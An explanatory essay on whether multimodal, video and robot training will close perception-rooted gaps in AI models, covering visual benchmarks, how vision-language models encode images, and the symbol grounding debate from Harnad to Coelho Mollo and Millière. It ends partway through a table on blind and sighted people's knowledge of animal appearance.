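# Whether multimodal and embodied training will close perception-rooted gaps in AI capability

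## How do AI models take in images, video and actions, and what counts as a perception-rooted gap?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Nearly all the leading AI models of 2026 work this way, and related models learn from video or control robots. Most were developed from language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. They do very well at mathematics and programming but still make mistakes about pictures that an ordinary adult would not. One explanation is that text leaves out much of what the senses supply. Researchers disagree about whether this is right and whether training on images, video, audio and robot experience will supply what is missing.

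Two results from 2026 show how uneven AI models' abilities are. FrontierMath is a benchmark, or standard test, made up of advanced mathematics problems. AI models solved about 2% of it when it launched in December 2024. By the summer of 2026, according to the essay *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable had reached about 90% and OpenAI's newest models scored slightly higher. In November, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested one of those OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra, on a simpler kind of question. The model had to say how many rings in a picture full of coloured rings had exactly the same colour as one marked ring. The correct answer is 106, but the model answered 56, 78 and 121 in three tries.

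Su and colleagues included a question only if three people had each solved it independently. They also excluded questions that models already answered reliably, so the rings show that such failures exist, but not how often they happen. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models correctly answered 96% to 98% of a set of easy questions from Google on a single try, though 73% of the wrong answers were visual. Models do not fail at every task that involves pictures. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored well above the human score on mathematics problems with figures, but below it on counting objects.

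### What counts as a perception-rooted gap

A perception-rooted gap is a task that people find easy but a model fails because it does not extract or use information in the sensory input. The ring question is clearly easy for people, but it is harder to establish why a model fails it, since a wrong number could have several causes. Su and colleagues warn that some of the failures they recorded could be due to a misunderstood question, a slip in reasoning or a grading error.

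Gaps in knowledge are the easiest to rule out as perception-rooted. Rasheed and colleagues found that models could locate and outline cell nuclei on pathology slides but had much more trouble naming the type of nucleus, which most people couldn't do either without training. For robots, gaps in motor skill also need to be distinguished from gaps in perception. A robot that locates a cup exactly and then knocks it over has a motor problem, while one that reaches for the wrong spot because it misjudged the distance has a perceptual one.

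Separating perception from reasoning takes an experiment, and the usual one replaces the picture with a correct description in words. If the model now succeeds, its reasoning was good enough and the trouble lay in getting information out of the picture. Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Perception*, did this with physics and geometry problems. Of the physics problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed with the diagram, it solved 61% once it had a human-written description. LLaMA-4 Maverick solved only 7%, so for that model something other than the diagram was usually the obstacle. (Both models are old by now.)

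In *See, Think, Use*, Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a starker version with pictures of familiar things edited to break the usual count, such as a pig with an extra leg. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, counted correctly in 4.2% of cases from the picture and in 100% when a sentence stated the count. Because the sentence nearly gives the answer, the 100% rules out little more than a misunderstood question. In a more informative step, they asked the model to draw a box around each leg or other part, and it drew the right number of boxes for 28.6% of the pictures. So in some cases it had located every part and still gave the usual number. The definition therefore covers information that a model extracts but fails to use.

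The replacement test is imperfect because it changes the format of the problem as well as the quality of the information. A model given text in place of images may fail because it handles that kind of text badly. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), a study of how models learn visual concepts from a few examples, Qwen3-VL 2B scored 53% with the images and 46% with a correct list of what was in them.

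Whether a gap counts as perception-rooted depends on the model as well as the task. In *Perception or Reasoning?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how many of a model's errors disappeared with better visual information and how many with better reasoning. On one general benchmark, better reasoning fixed more errors for two Qwen models, while better visual information fixed more for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

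Some failures are borderline cases. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 8,573 wrong answers to questions that people answer intuitively. It attributes 53% to perception, 5% to reasoning and 41% to "latent inference", or working out something the picture does not show, such as a person's motive or the number of objects behind an obstacle. By the definition above, failures of latent inference count as perception-rooted only where the model missed a visible clue that the inference depends on.

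### From pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. A picture must also be converted into vectors. Google's Gemma 3 is a useful example because *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes at every step.

1. The model starts with a square image, 896 pixels on a side, and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.
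2. A vision encoder, the part of the model that turns images into lists of numbers, produces one vector per patch. As it does so it mixes in information from the other patches, so a patch's vector can reflect its surroundings.
3. The model averages the vectors in each 4 × 4 block of patches, which leaves 16 × 16, or 256, vectors. Fewer vectors mean less computation later.
4. A projection layer converts these to the length that the language model uses for words. They are now visual tokens, and they go into the prompt with the question.
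5. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, drawing on the visual tokens and the text.

From step 4 onwards, the language model cannot access the pixels unless it has a tool to crop or enlarge the image and feed it through again. Designs differ in how much they compress. The figures for the two Qwen models below come from *VTCBench* (2025), and the last two columns are calculated from them.

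| Model | Patch side (pixels) | Visual tokens for an 896 × 896 image | Area per token (pixels) | Share of that area under a two-pixel line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 14 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 3.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 14 | 1,024 | 28 × 28 | 7.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 16 | 784 | 32 × 32 | 6.3% |

Suppose an image shows a black line two pixels wide running straight down a white background. The line covers 2 of the 14 columns in each patch it crosses, and the encoder receives every one of those pixels. Gemma 3 then averages the vectors for patches that contain the line (usually 4 of the 16 in a block) with those for patches that contain only white. Information about the line can survive this averaging if training has taught the encoder to record something like "thin dark vertical line, left of centre" in its vectors. Fine position is more likely to be lost. Whether the line touches a circle or stops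 two pixels short of it is a difference within a single token, and that token's vector must also represent everything else in the block.

Shrinking an image removes detail that no later step can recover. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, resizes every image to 336 × 336 pixels (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). At that size the line is three quarters of a pixel wide, and two such lines with a two-pixel gap between them can blur into one. Newer models mostly accept images at or near their original size and use more tokens for larger ones. When Ding and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL-8B from at most 256 visual tokens to at least 1,024, its accuracy on questions about small objects in large photographs rose from 59% to 83%. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes another remedy, in which the model adds vectors from three depths of the encoder to the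 first three layers of the language model so that low-level detail reaches it more directly.

### What the encoder learns from captions

Gemma 3's encoder is SigLIP, and Qwen3-VL's is its successor, SigLIP 2. Encoders of this family learn by contrastive training on images and their captions. Developers collect a large batch of image-caption pairs from the web. The image encoder turns each picture into a vector, a second network does the same for each caption, and training pulls the vectors of true pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart. SigLIP treats every combination of image *i* and caption *j* as a yes-or-no question, with the loss

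$$\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,s_{ij}+b)}\right)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of the two vectors, $z_{ij}$ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and *t* and *b* are numbers that the model learns. (OpenAI's earlier CLIP has the model pick the right caption out of the whole batch.) The loss falls when the encoder captures whatever tells one caption from another. For a photo with the caption "dog on a beach", the dog and the beach help. The number of fence posts behind the dog does not, because no caption in the batch is likely to mention it, so the encoder gains nothing by recording it.

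Web captions contain little detail about the images they accompany. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) describes them as mostly short alt-texts, the labels that web pages attach to images. For the later stages of training, the Qwen team used a model to rewrite sparse captions, adding the attributes of objects and their layout. Training on these fuller captions encourages the whole system to retain more information from the image.

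### Attaching an encoder, or training on everything from the start

Developers have usually built vision-language models by attaching an encoder to a finished language model, an approach called late fusion. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen team first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only the small network between them, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained the whole system on roughly two trillion more tokens of mixed text, images and video. A language model used this way can therefore still adapt to images, but only after it has learned from text alone.

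The alternative, called early fusion or native multimodal training, mixes text and images from the start of training. Some developers still begin with a ready-made image encoder, while others omit it. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), for example, describes a model in which a single projection layer feeds image patches directly into the main network. Omitting the encoder avoids the bias of contrastive training, but the model must then learn to process images from its own training data, and what it learns depends on which visual details help it fit those data.

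Liew and colleagues compared the two schedules using the same encoder and a fixed amount of data. Early mixing preserved text ability better, while late mixing predicted captions with lower error but did not score better on visual tests. Late mixing's advantage on captions shrank with the square root of model size, so quadrupling the size halved it, while the loss of text ability stayed about the same. Their largest model had 3.5 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so applying these results to frontier models requires a long extrapolation. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that early fusion was ahead in every comparison, but that its lead narrowed as computation grew. Both studies favour early mixing but disagree about how its advantage changes with scale, possibly because they compared different designs.

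### Video and action

Video adds time, and a vision-language model takes in a clip as a series of frames. Qwen3-VL, for instance, puts a written timestamp before each group of frames. Other models, called world models, learn to predict how a scene will change, ideally given an action. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic form as predicting the next state $s_{t+1}$ from the current state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. Some world models generate the future frames, and others predict only an abstract description of them. Most internet video is action-free, meaning it carries no record of the motor commands or forces behind what it shows.

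A vision-language-action model is a vision-language model that developers train further to output robot movements. Each training example pairs camera images and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", with the commands that moved the robot at that moment. The new model starts out missing any visual details that the original model's encoder fails to record.

### What a probe can and cannot show

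A model's description of a picture is weak evidence of what the model has extracted from it, because the description is itself an output that can be wrong. To look inside the model, researchers use a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal states. To test whether a model registers that two circles touch, a researcher feeds it many pictures, some with touching circles and some without, and records the vectors at one layer. The researcher trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart from those vectors alone, then tests it on vectors from new pictures.

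If the probe does much better than chance, the information is present at that layer. Probing both the encoder's output and a layer deep in the language model can show how far into the model a detail is preserved. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the information may be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. A more powerful classifier might read it, but it might also compute the answer from other information in the vectors. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, a study cited by Ding and colleagues, experimenters blurred the part of the image that a question was about. A probe on the encoder detected the blur, but the model's answer rarely changed.

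### Three possible answers

The first possible answer is that more sensory data will be enough. If so, current designs would improve steadily with more images, fuller captions, more video and more robot recordings, including on visual tasks they were not trained for.

Another view is that the design must change. If resizing or averaging removes detail, or if the training objective never rewards keeping it, more data of the same kind will run into the same limit. Errors would then level off as data grew, but fall when someone changed the resolution, the objective or the architecture.

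The fault may also lie in how the model uses information that it already receives or that text could supply. If so, better prompting or training in reasoning should fix many errors without new sensory data. Ding and colleagues found some support for this. Making the model locate the objects before answering corrected its counts when its bounding boxes were right. Yang and colleagues' results were less favourable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, helped least where better visual information would have fixed the most errors.

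Progress alone will not show why a gap closed. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial judgement, GPT-6 Astra outscored people at questions such as which objects are near another, although it has no special components for three-dimensional geometry. The paper could not determine whether scale, data or something else was responsible.

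## Why might a model trained on text lack something that the senses supply?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, David Chalmers (2024) quotes Aquinas for the view that the intellect contains nothing that was not first in the senses, and contrasts this with Descartes's view that the pure intellect thinks without them. In AI, the dispute now concerns two claims about models trained only on text. The meaning thesis is that such a model means nothing by its words, even when it uses them correctly, because only its readers connect a word like "horse" with horses. The performance thesis is that such a model will do some things worse than a system that has seen and handled objects.

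People often conflate claims about a language model's awareness with claims about its common sense. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun moved in one sentence from saying that language models have no world to be aware of to saying that their common sense is only skin deep.

### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the meaning thesis its best-known form in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about the AI of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules. The rules depended only on the symbols' shapes, which were arbitrary, as the letters of "horse" are. Harnad compared such a program to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered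 ancient scripts, but Harnad thought a purely symbolic program was like someone with no first language, who could never begin.

Grounding is the connection between a system's internal states and the things they are about. Harnad thought it had to run through the senses, and proposed a way to build it up:

1. The system forms "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shape a horse casts on the retina. By comparing them it can tell two horses apart.
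2. It learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever might pass for a horse. The name "horse" attaches to these.
3. It combines names into descriptions. Given "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from the words alone, and could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Even on Harnad's account, only the elementary words need contact with the senses, and the rest of the language is grounded through them. A system with a sensory base can therefore learn a great deal from words.

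The argument applies less neatly to today's models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a language model's vectors are not arbitrary in the way Harnad's symbols were, because words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. They think the difficulty remains, because the model still only relates numbers to other numbers, as Harnad's system related symbols to other symbols. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and suggested them as the mechanism for learning categorical representations.

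Contrastive encoders such as SigLIP do something close to Harnad's second step, because they keep mainly the visual information that distinguishes one caption from another. A model with such an encoder could therefore have a well-grounded word for "horse" and still miscount a horse's legs, since the number of legs does not separate horses from donkeys. Judging whether two circles touch requires something closer to the faithful copy in step 1. Harnad's test requires a system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. A model that miscounts legs fails part of that test, and connecting each elementary word to sensory input would not be enough to pass it.

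### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a relation between an expression, *e*, and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, *i*. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. A model that learns by predicting text is given only *e*, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

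In their illustration, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict how one speaker answers the other. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It handles small talk well. But when the remaining speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only send back vague praise, because it doesn't know what ropes and coconuts are. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't give her any useful advice.

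Unlike Harnad's dictionary argument, the octopus argument is also about behaviour, so observation can count against it. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière noted that language models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Unlike the octopus, which had overheard two people chatting about their days, a language model is trained on text that includes instructions for building catapults and advice about bears.

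Replying that plausible advice doesn't amount to understanding preserves the thesis about meaning but abandons the prediction. The argument may also cover few real models. Bender and Koller accept that computer code contains unit tests, which pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret them would have partial grounding. Ordinary text has plenty of similar material, such as recipes followed by comments on how the dish turned out. If that also counts as partial grounding, hardly any large model has learned from form alone.

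A second example from Bender and Koller is closer to perception. In it, a model trains on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to link the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. They call the test patently unfair and say that this is the point, because the unfairness comes from the missing link between words and pictures. Vision-language models get that link from captions, so the argument doesn't apply to them, though they still miscount.

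### A child's eyes and a language model's text

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for twelve years and now runs AMI Labs, argues mainly for the performance thesis. Language models pass exams, he says, but there are no domestic robots, and no machine can do what a house cat does. He thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) reports his estimate that all the text on the internet comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and that a four-year-old has taken in about as much through the eyes alone.

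The child's figure comes from multiplying waking hours by the capacity of the optic nerves. At about two megabytes a second,

$$16{,}000\ \text{h} \times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h} \times 2\times10^{6}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}.$$

LeCun's comparison of the data a child sees with the text a language model trains on is multiplied correctly, but its inputs have changed. In the interview transcribed in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the text at 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces the calculation, which assumes a million fibres per eye, each carrying ten bytes a second. It gives the child fifty times as much data as the largest language models. *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* gives the rate as one megabyte a second, which reduces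 the child's advantage to roughly nothing. LeCun's conclusion that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence has stayed the same, so it can't depend much on the byte count.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of information. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes up about 187 megabytes a second, but a streaming service can send much the same picture in less than one megabyte a second. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured how much information people express through their behaviour. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is predictable. They found similar rates for other skills and estimated that human behaviour expresses about 10 bits a second, while roughly a billion bits a second arrive at the senses.

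| What the rate measures | Rate | Total over 16,000 hours | Compared with 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optic nerves, LeCun's earlier figure | 20 megabytes/s | 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes | 12 times as much |
| Optic nerves, middle figure | 2 megabytes/s | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes | about the same |
| Optic nerves, lowest figure | 1 megabyte/s | 5.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes | about half |
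| Human behaviour, Zheng and Meister | 10 bits/s | 7.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> bytes | less than a millionth |

The last row counts only behavioural output, and a child may learn a great deal from looking without showing it in their behaviour at the time, so the row does not refute LeCun. It also uses uncompressed text, though compressing the text to one bit per character would change the ratio only by a factor of eight. Across the table, the ratio can change by a factor of sixteen million depending on what one counts, and nobody knows which count tracks learning.

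According to Le, LeCun agrees that video is more redundant than text but replies that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy. In self-supervised learning, a model predicts one part of its data from another, without human labels. If the data had no redundancy, no part would help predict the rest, and the model would have nothing to learn. A film of a falling bottle compresses well because each frame largely determines the next, and a model that learns this pattern has learned something about how objects fall.

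That is a good reply to the complaint that redundant data are useless, but it doesn't justify the comparison between a child's visual input and the internet's text. A day-long film of a blank wall is almost entirely redundant, and a model would learn almost nothing from it after the first second. Learners benefit from regularities they have not yet picked up, and neither side has measured how much of this a child's visual input or the internet's text contains. Text is also highly redundant, which is why predicting the next word works.

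Volume does not seem to be the obstacle either. YouTube users upload roughly 500 hours of video a minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that self-supervised learning turned out to be much harder from video than from text, and he blames methods that try to predict every pixel. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said that machines need world models, and that building them will require a new approach as well as new kinds of data. This suggests he does not think more sensory data will be enough. The byte comparison also does not easily explain why people blind from birth, who receive none of these bytes, still know a good deal about the visible world.

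### Spatial intelligence

In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist behind the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs and a founder of World Labs, defines spatial intelligence as the ability to perceive, imagine and act in three-dimensional space. She argues that animals' intelligence grew out of a loop between perceiving and acting long before language existed, and that people still rely on spatial intelligence when they park a car or picture a molecule's shape. Watson and Crick worked out the structure of DNA partly by building physical models of it.

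Li also criticizes models that already train on pictures. She wrote that the best of them rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, or at mentally rotating objects. She proposes a world model that generates consistent three-dimensional scenes, accepts many kinds of input and predicts what an action will change. So she is arguing for a different kind of training and design, and would not expect more captioned photographs to be enough.

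Li's argument has two weaknesses. Evolution's route to intelligence may not be the only one, since language models became very good at mathematics without first learning to move about. The evidence about current models also goes out of date quickly. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored better than humans on *FlowBench*, though that test covers only some of the abilities Li lists, so her diagnosis may still hold for the others.

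### Thinking without senses

Chalmers challenges the strongest version of the claim, that nothing can think unless it can sense or once could. A single possible exception would refute it, and he proposes a "pure thinker", a being that thinks about arithmetic but has never had any senses, including bodily ones, or even mental imagery. He finds nothing incoherent in the idea and takes such a being to be possible unless some fact about thought rules it out.

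Chalmers then considers theories that might rule out a pure thinker, a being that thinks but has no senses. Concepts may consist partly of sensory representations, or thinking may depend on a body, on action or on links with the environment. Each theory has a weak version, about some thoughts, and a strong version, about all of them. Only a strong version would rule out the pure thinker, and Chalmers thinks the evidence favours the weak ones. For example, the concept *red* plausibly has a sensory part, but this is much less plausible for the concept *two*.

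A pure thinker, which has no senses, would still miss a lot because it could not fully grasp *red* or *loud*, or perhaps *walking*, and it might have only a mathematical conception of space. If it could also read and write, it could fill some of these gaps. After reading enough about Barack Obama, it could think about him much as most people who have never met him do. Chalmers considers a pure thinker with language a closer parallel to a language model than one without, though he does not argue that language models think.

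His argument infers what is possible from what we can conceive. Many philosophers reject that step, and he calls his arguments "far from conclusive". Later in the paper, he turns to a question that matters more for capability gaps, whether sensing improves performance on tasks set entirely in words. He observes that the text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 scored about the same on exams, and he expects this to hold generally for powerful models, provided the text-only model receives the same information in writing.

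Chalmers's comparison requires text and sensory input to carry the same information, and web text does not meet that condition. A colour image 896 pixels on a side consists of about 2.4 million numbers. People describe it as "dog on a beach", though in principle someone could type out all the numbers for a language model. The tasks in question here come with a picture, and his argument does not rule out that a model without visual training would do badly at them.

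### Reference without a body

Coelho Mollo and Millière reject the meaning thesis. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. One is sensorimotor grounding, which links a word's representation to representations of sights, sounds and movements inside the same system. This was Harnad's solution, but they think it falls short because it ties one internal representation to another. In their view, meaning depends on referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing in the world that it represents.

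The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because its training text was written by people in contact with the world. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium also rely on information from others. Fine-tuning can supply the history of selection. When developers reward a chatbot for accurate answers, training preserves internal states that help it answer correctly, and whether an answer is correct depends on the world.

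Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that multimodality and embodiment are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They aren't necessary if a text-only model can meet both conditions. To show that they aren't sufficient, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything its wearer senses and does. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of millions of these recordings would learn rich links between sights, sounds, words and movements. But its only contact with the world would be through recordings of people's lives, much as a language model's is through their writing. A model that takes in pixels could likewise learn only patterns among pixels.

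The weakest step is probably fine-tuning. Human raters reward answers that they judge to be true, but they can be fooled, so training may give the model the function of satisfying raters. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's own summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that engineers also choose the internal states of a simple automatic controller because those states guide successful behaviour. Either the controller represents the world too, which some will find hard to accept, or the conditions are too easy to meet. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

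The imagined recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose that a model trained on them might well talk more convincingly than a language model. So they deny the meaning thesis but allow that the performance thesis could well be true.

### Why only the performance thesis predicts gaps

Even if the meaning thesis is true and a text-only model's words are about nothing, it does not follow that the model will make any particular error. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's retelling of the octopus story, the humans may never notice the switch, yet the replies still seem meaningless. Harnad drew on John Searle's Chinese room, where a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering in it and, by stipulation, is never detected. If words can lack meaning while behaviour is flawless, we cannot use their lack of meaning to predict where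 behaviour will go wrong.

Even if the thesis is false and the model's words do refer, the model can still make errors. Someone who has only read about Paris means Paris by "Paris" but may give bad directions there.

Bender and Koller connect the two theses with an extra premise, that people constantly have new things to say about a changing world. They conclude that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless responses and would eventually make a mistake. This claim is about how well a system handles new cases, so researchers can test it without settling what meaning is.

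The performance thesis makes predictions once someone specifies what text leaves out. Gaps should be large for things people rarely put into words, such as exactly where two lines meet or how hard to grip a wet glass, and small for things they write about at length. The gaps should also shrink as training adds the missing kind of experience.

Training only on text cannot fully explain the perceptual failures of the leading models, because they already train on images. GPT-6 Astra, for example, miscounted the matching rings in a picture it was given. A defender of sensory training has to argue that such models trained on too little visual data, on the wrong kind, or too late, after text had shaped them. How much images could add depends on how much of the visible world people had already described in words.

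## How much of the perceivable world can be learned from text?

Text carries a surprising amount of information about how things look, some in plain description and some in which words people use together. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that language models trained only on text arranged colour words much as people arrange colours, with red closer to orange than to green. A year later, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed GPT-3 what "left" meant in a small grid of text characters, and it could then work out some related words, such as "right", without further examples. But colours and directions are small, orderly domains, and newer studies have tested thousands of ordinary words.

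### Rating words by sense

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared existing human ratings of about 4,442 English words with ratings from four 2023 models. Of the 18 rating scales, seven covered qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word's meaning is. Six measured how strongly people experience the thing through a given sense, such as smell, and five measured how strongly they experience it through actions with a given body part, such as the hand. The researchers gave the models almost the same instructions, but asked how strongly "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept answering that they had no bodies.

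On each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less well than people agreed with one another. They found no evidence of such a gap in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensory scales (seven scales for each of four models), 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor cases. A second analysis compared the whole pattern of similarities between words. OpenAI's models again did worst on the motor scales, while Google's did about equally badly on the sensory and motor ones.

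Qihui Xu and colleagues suggest that the motor results may be poor because people seldom describe movements in words, or because the meaning of action words depends more on having a body. The first reason fits the prediction that gaps will be largest for things people rarely write about.

They also compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which they describe as trained on text and images, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which they describe as trained on text alone. GPT-4 and Gemini agreed better with people mainly on scales closely tied to vision. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for instance, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for concreteness but stayed at 0.64 for arousal, or how exciting a word is. How closely a scale was tied to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and for 26% of the variation in how much Gemini improved on PaLM 2.

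It's hard to know whether the images were responsible. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and OpenAI has published little about how it trained either model. Researchers also disagree about whether GPT-4 counts as a text-only model. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) used another version of GPT-4 as its example of a model trained exclusively on text.

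GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, is further evidence that accepting images does not ensure humanlike judgments about vision. Its ratings of how visual things are had a correlation of −0.08 with people's in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026). The researchers then trained the model further on human ratings and tested it on a separate set of words. Its agreement with people on a combined measure of the 11 sensory and motor scales rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Even training on Dutch ratings raised the English result to 0.58. This training added only words and numbers, so much of the original shortfall probably came from how the model used what it knew, or from missing facts that a modest amount of text could supply.

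### Why the method of asking changes the answer

A rating scale helps a model by specifying which feature to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models with and without this help. Without it, each model had to list four properties or situations it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. Another model sorted the answers into four types: sensory or motor, emotional or internal, social, and mere word association.

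The researchers then correlated each model's mix of answer types with people's, word by word. No model got above r = 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In a second test with different words, the best model scored 0.33. The models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as colour and emotion. The best model then reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing.

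So the models could often recognise that a word was connected with an emotion, but tended not to mention the emotion unless asked. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked some of the human dimensions. Strengthening one of these features made the model list more properties of the matching type.

The 0.37 figure is less useful as evidence about perception because the words were abstract and the clearest shortfall was in emotions and internal states. The models mentioned sensory and motor properties about as often as people did, though often for different words. Several of the models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also trained on images, so the result does not isolate the effect of learning from text. The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the models, because the human ceiling comes from comparing one group's average with another's,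 while running one model ten times may be more like asking one person ten times.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined vectors inside Llama 3 70B, which had learned only by predicting text, rather than asking it for ratings or lists. They gave the model a description such as "Earth's natural satellite" and recorded the vector it formed before producing the word "moon". They did this for a large collection of everyday objects, then used the similarities between vectors to predict human judgements. Sorting the objects by their vectors into categories such as animals and food was 91% accurate.

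A harder test was to predict which of three pictured objects people had picked as the odd one out. The vectors predicted 52.4% of these choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Because people disagree, no method could be expected to get much above 67.7%, so learning from text got the model a little over half of the way from guessing to that ceiling. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Ningyu Xu and colleagues also used the vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at the objects. These predictions were most accurate in the areas that respond to categories of object and less accurate in the early visual areas.

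These methods measure different things. A rating shows whether a model can retrieve a fact about a named feature. A free list shows which features it mentions by default, and the odd-one-out test shows how much each feature affects its judgements of similarity. One can know that bananas are yellow and still ignore colour when deciding what a banana resembles, and something like this happens in people who have never seen one.

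### What people blind from birth know

Research has shown that people can learn a lot about colour without sight. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect them. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. But in a 2007 study by Connolly and colleagues, most of the blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables, yet they did not use colour to sort them into groups, according to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025).

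The obvious explanation for blind people's knowledge of appearance is that they remember what sighted people tell them. Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University tested this in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019). The researchers asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using an index that is higher when people use the same few words to describe the groups they made.

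| Feature | Agreement between blind and sighted groups (correlation) | How easily sighted people put it into words (index) | How closely sighted people's groups followed evolutionary relatedness (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

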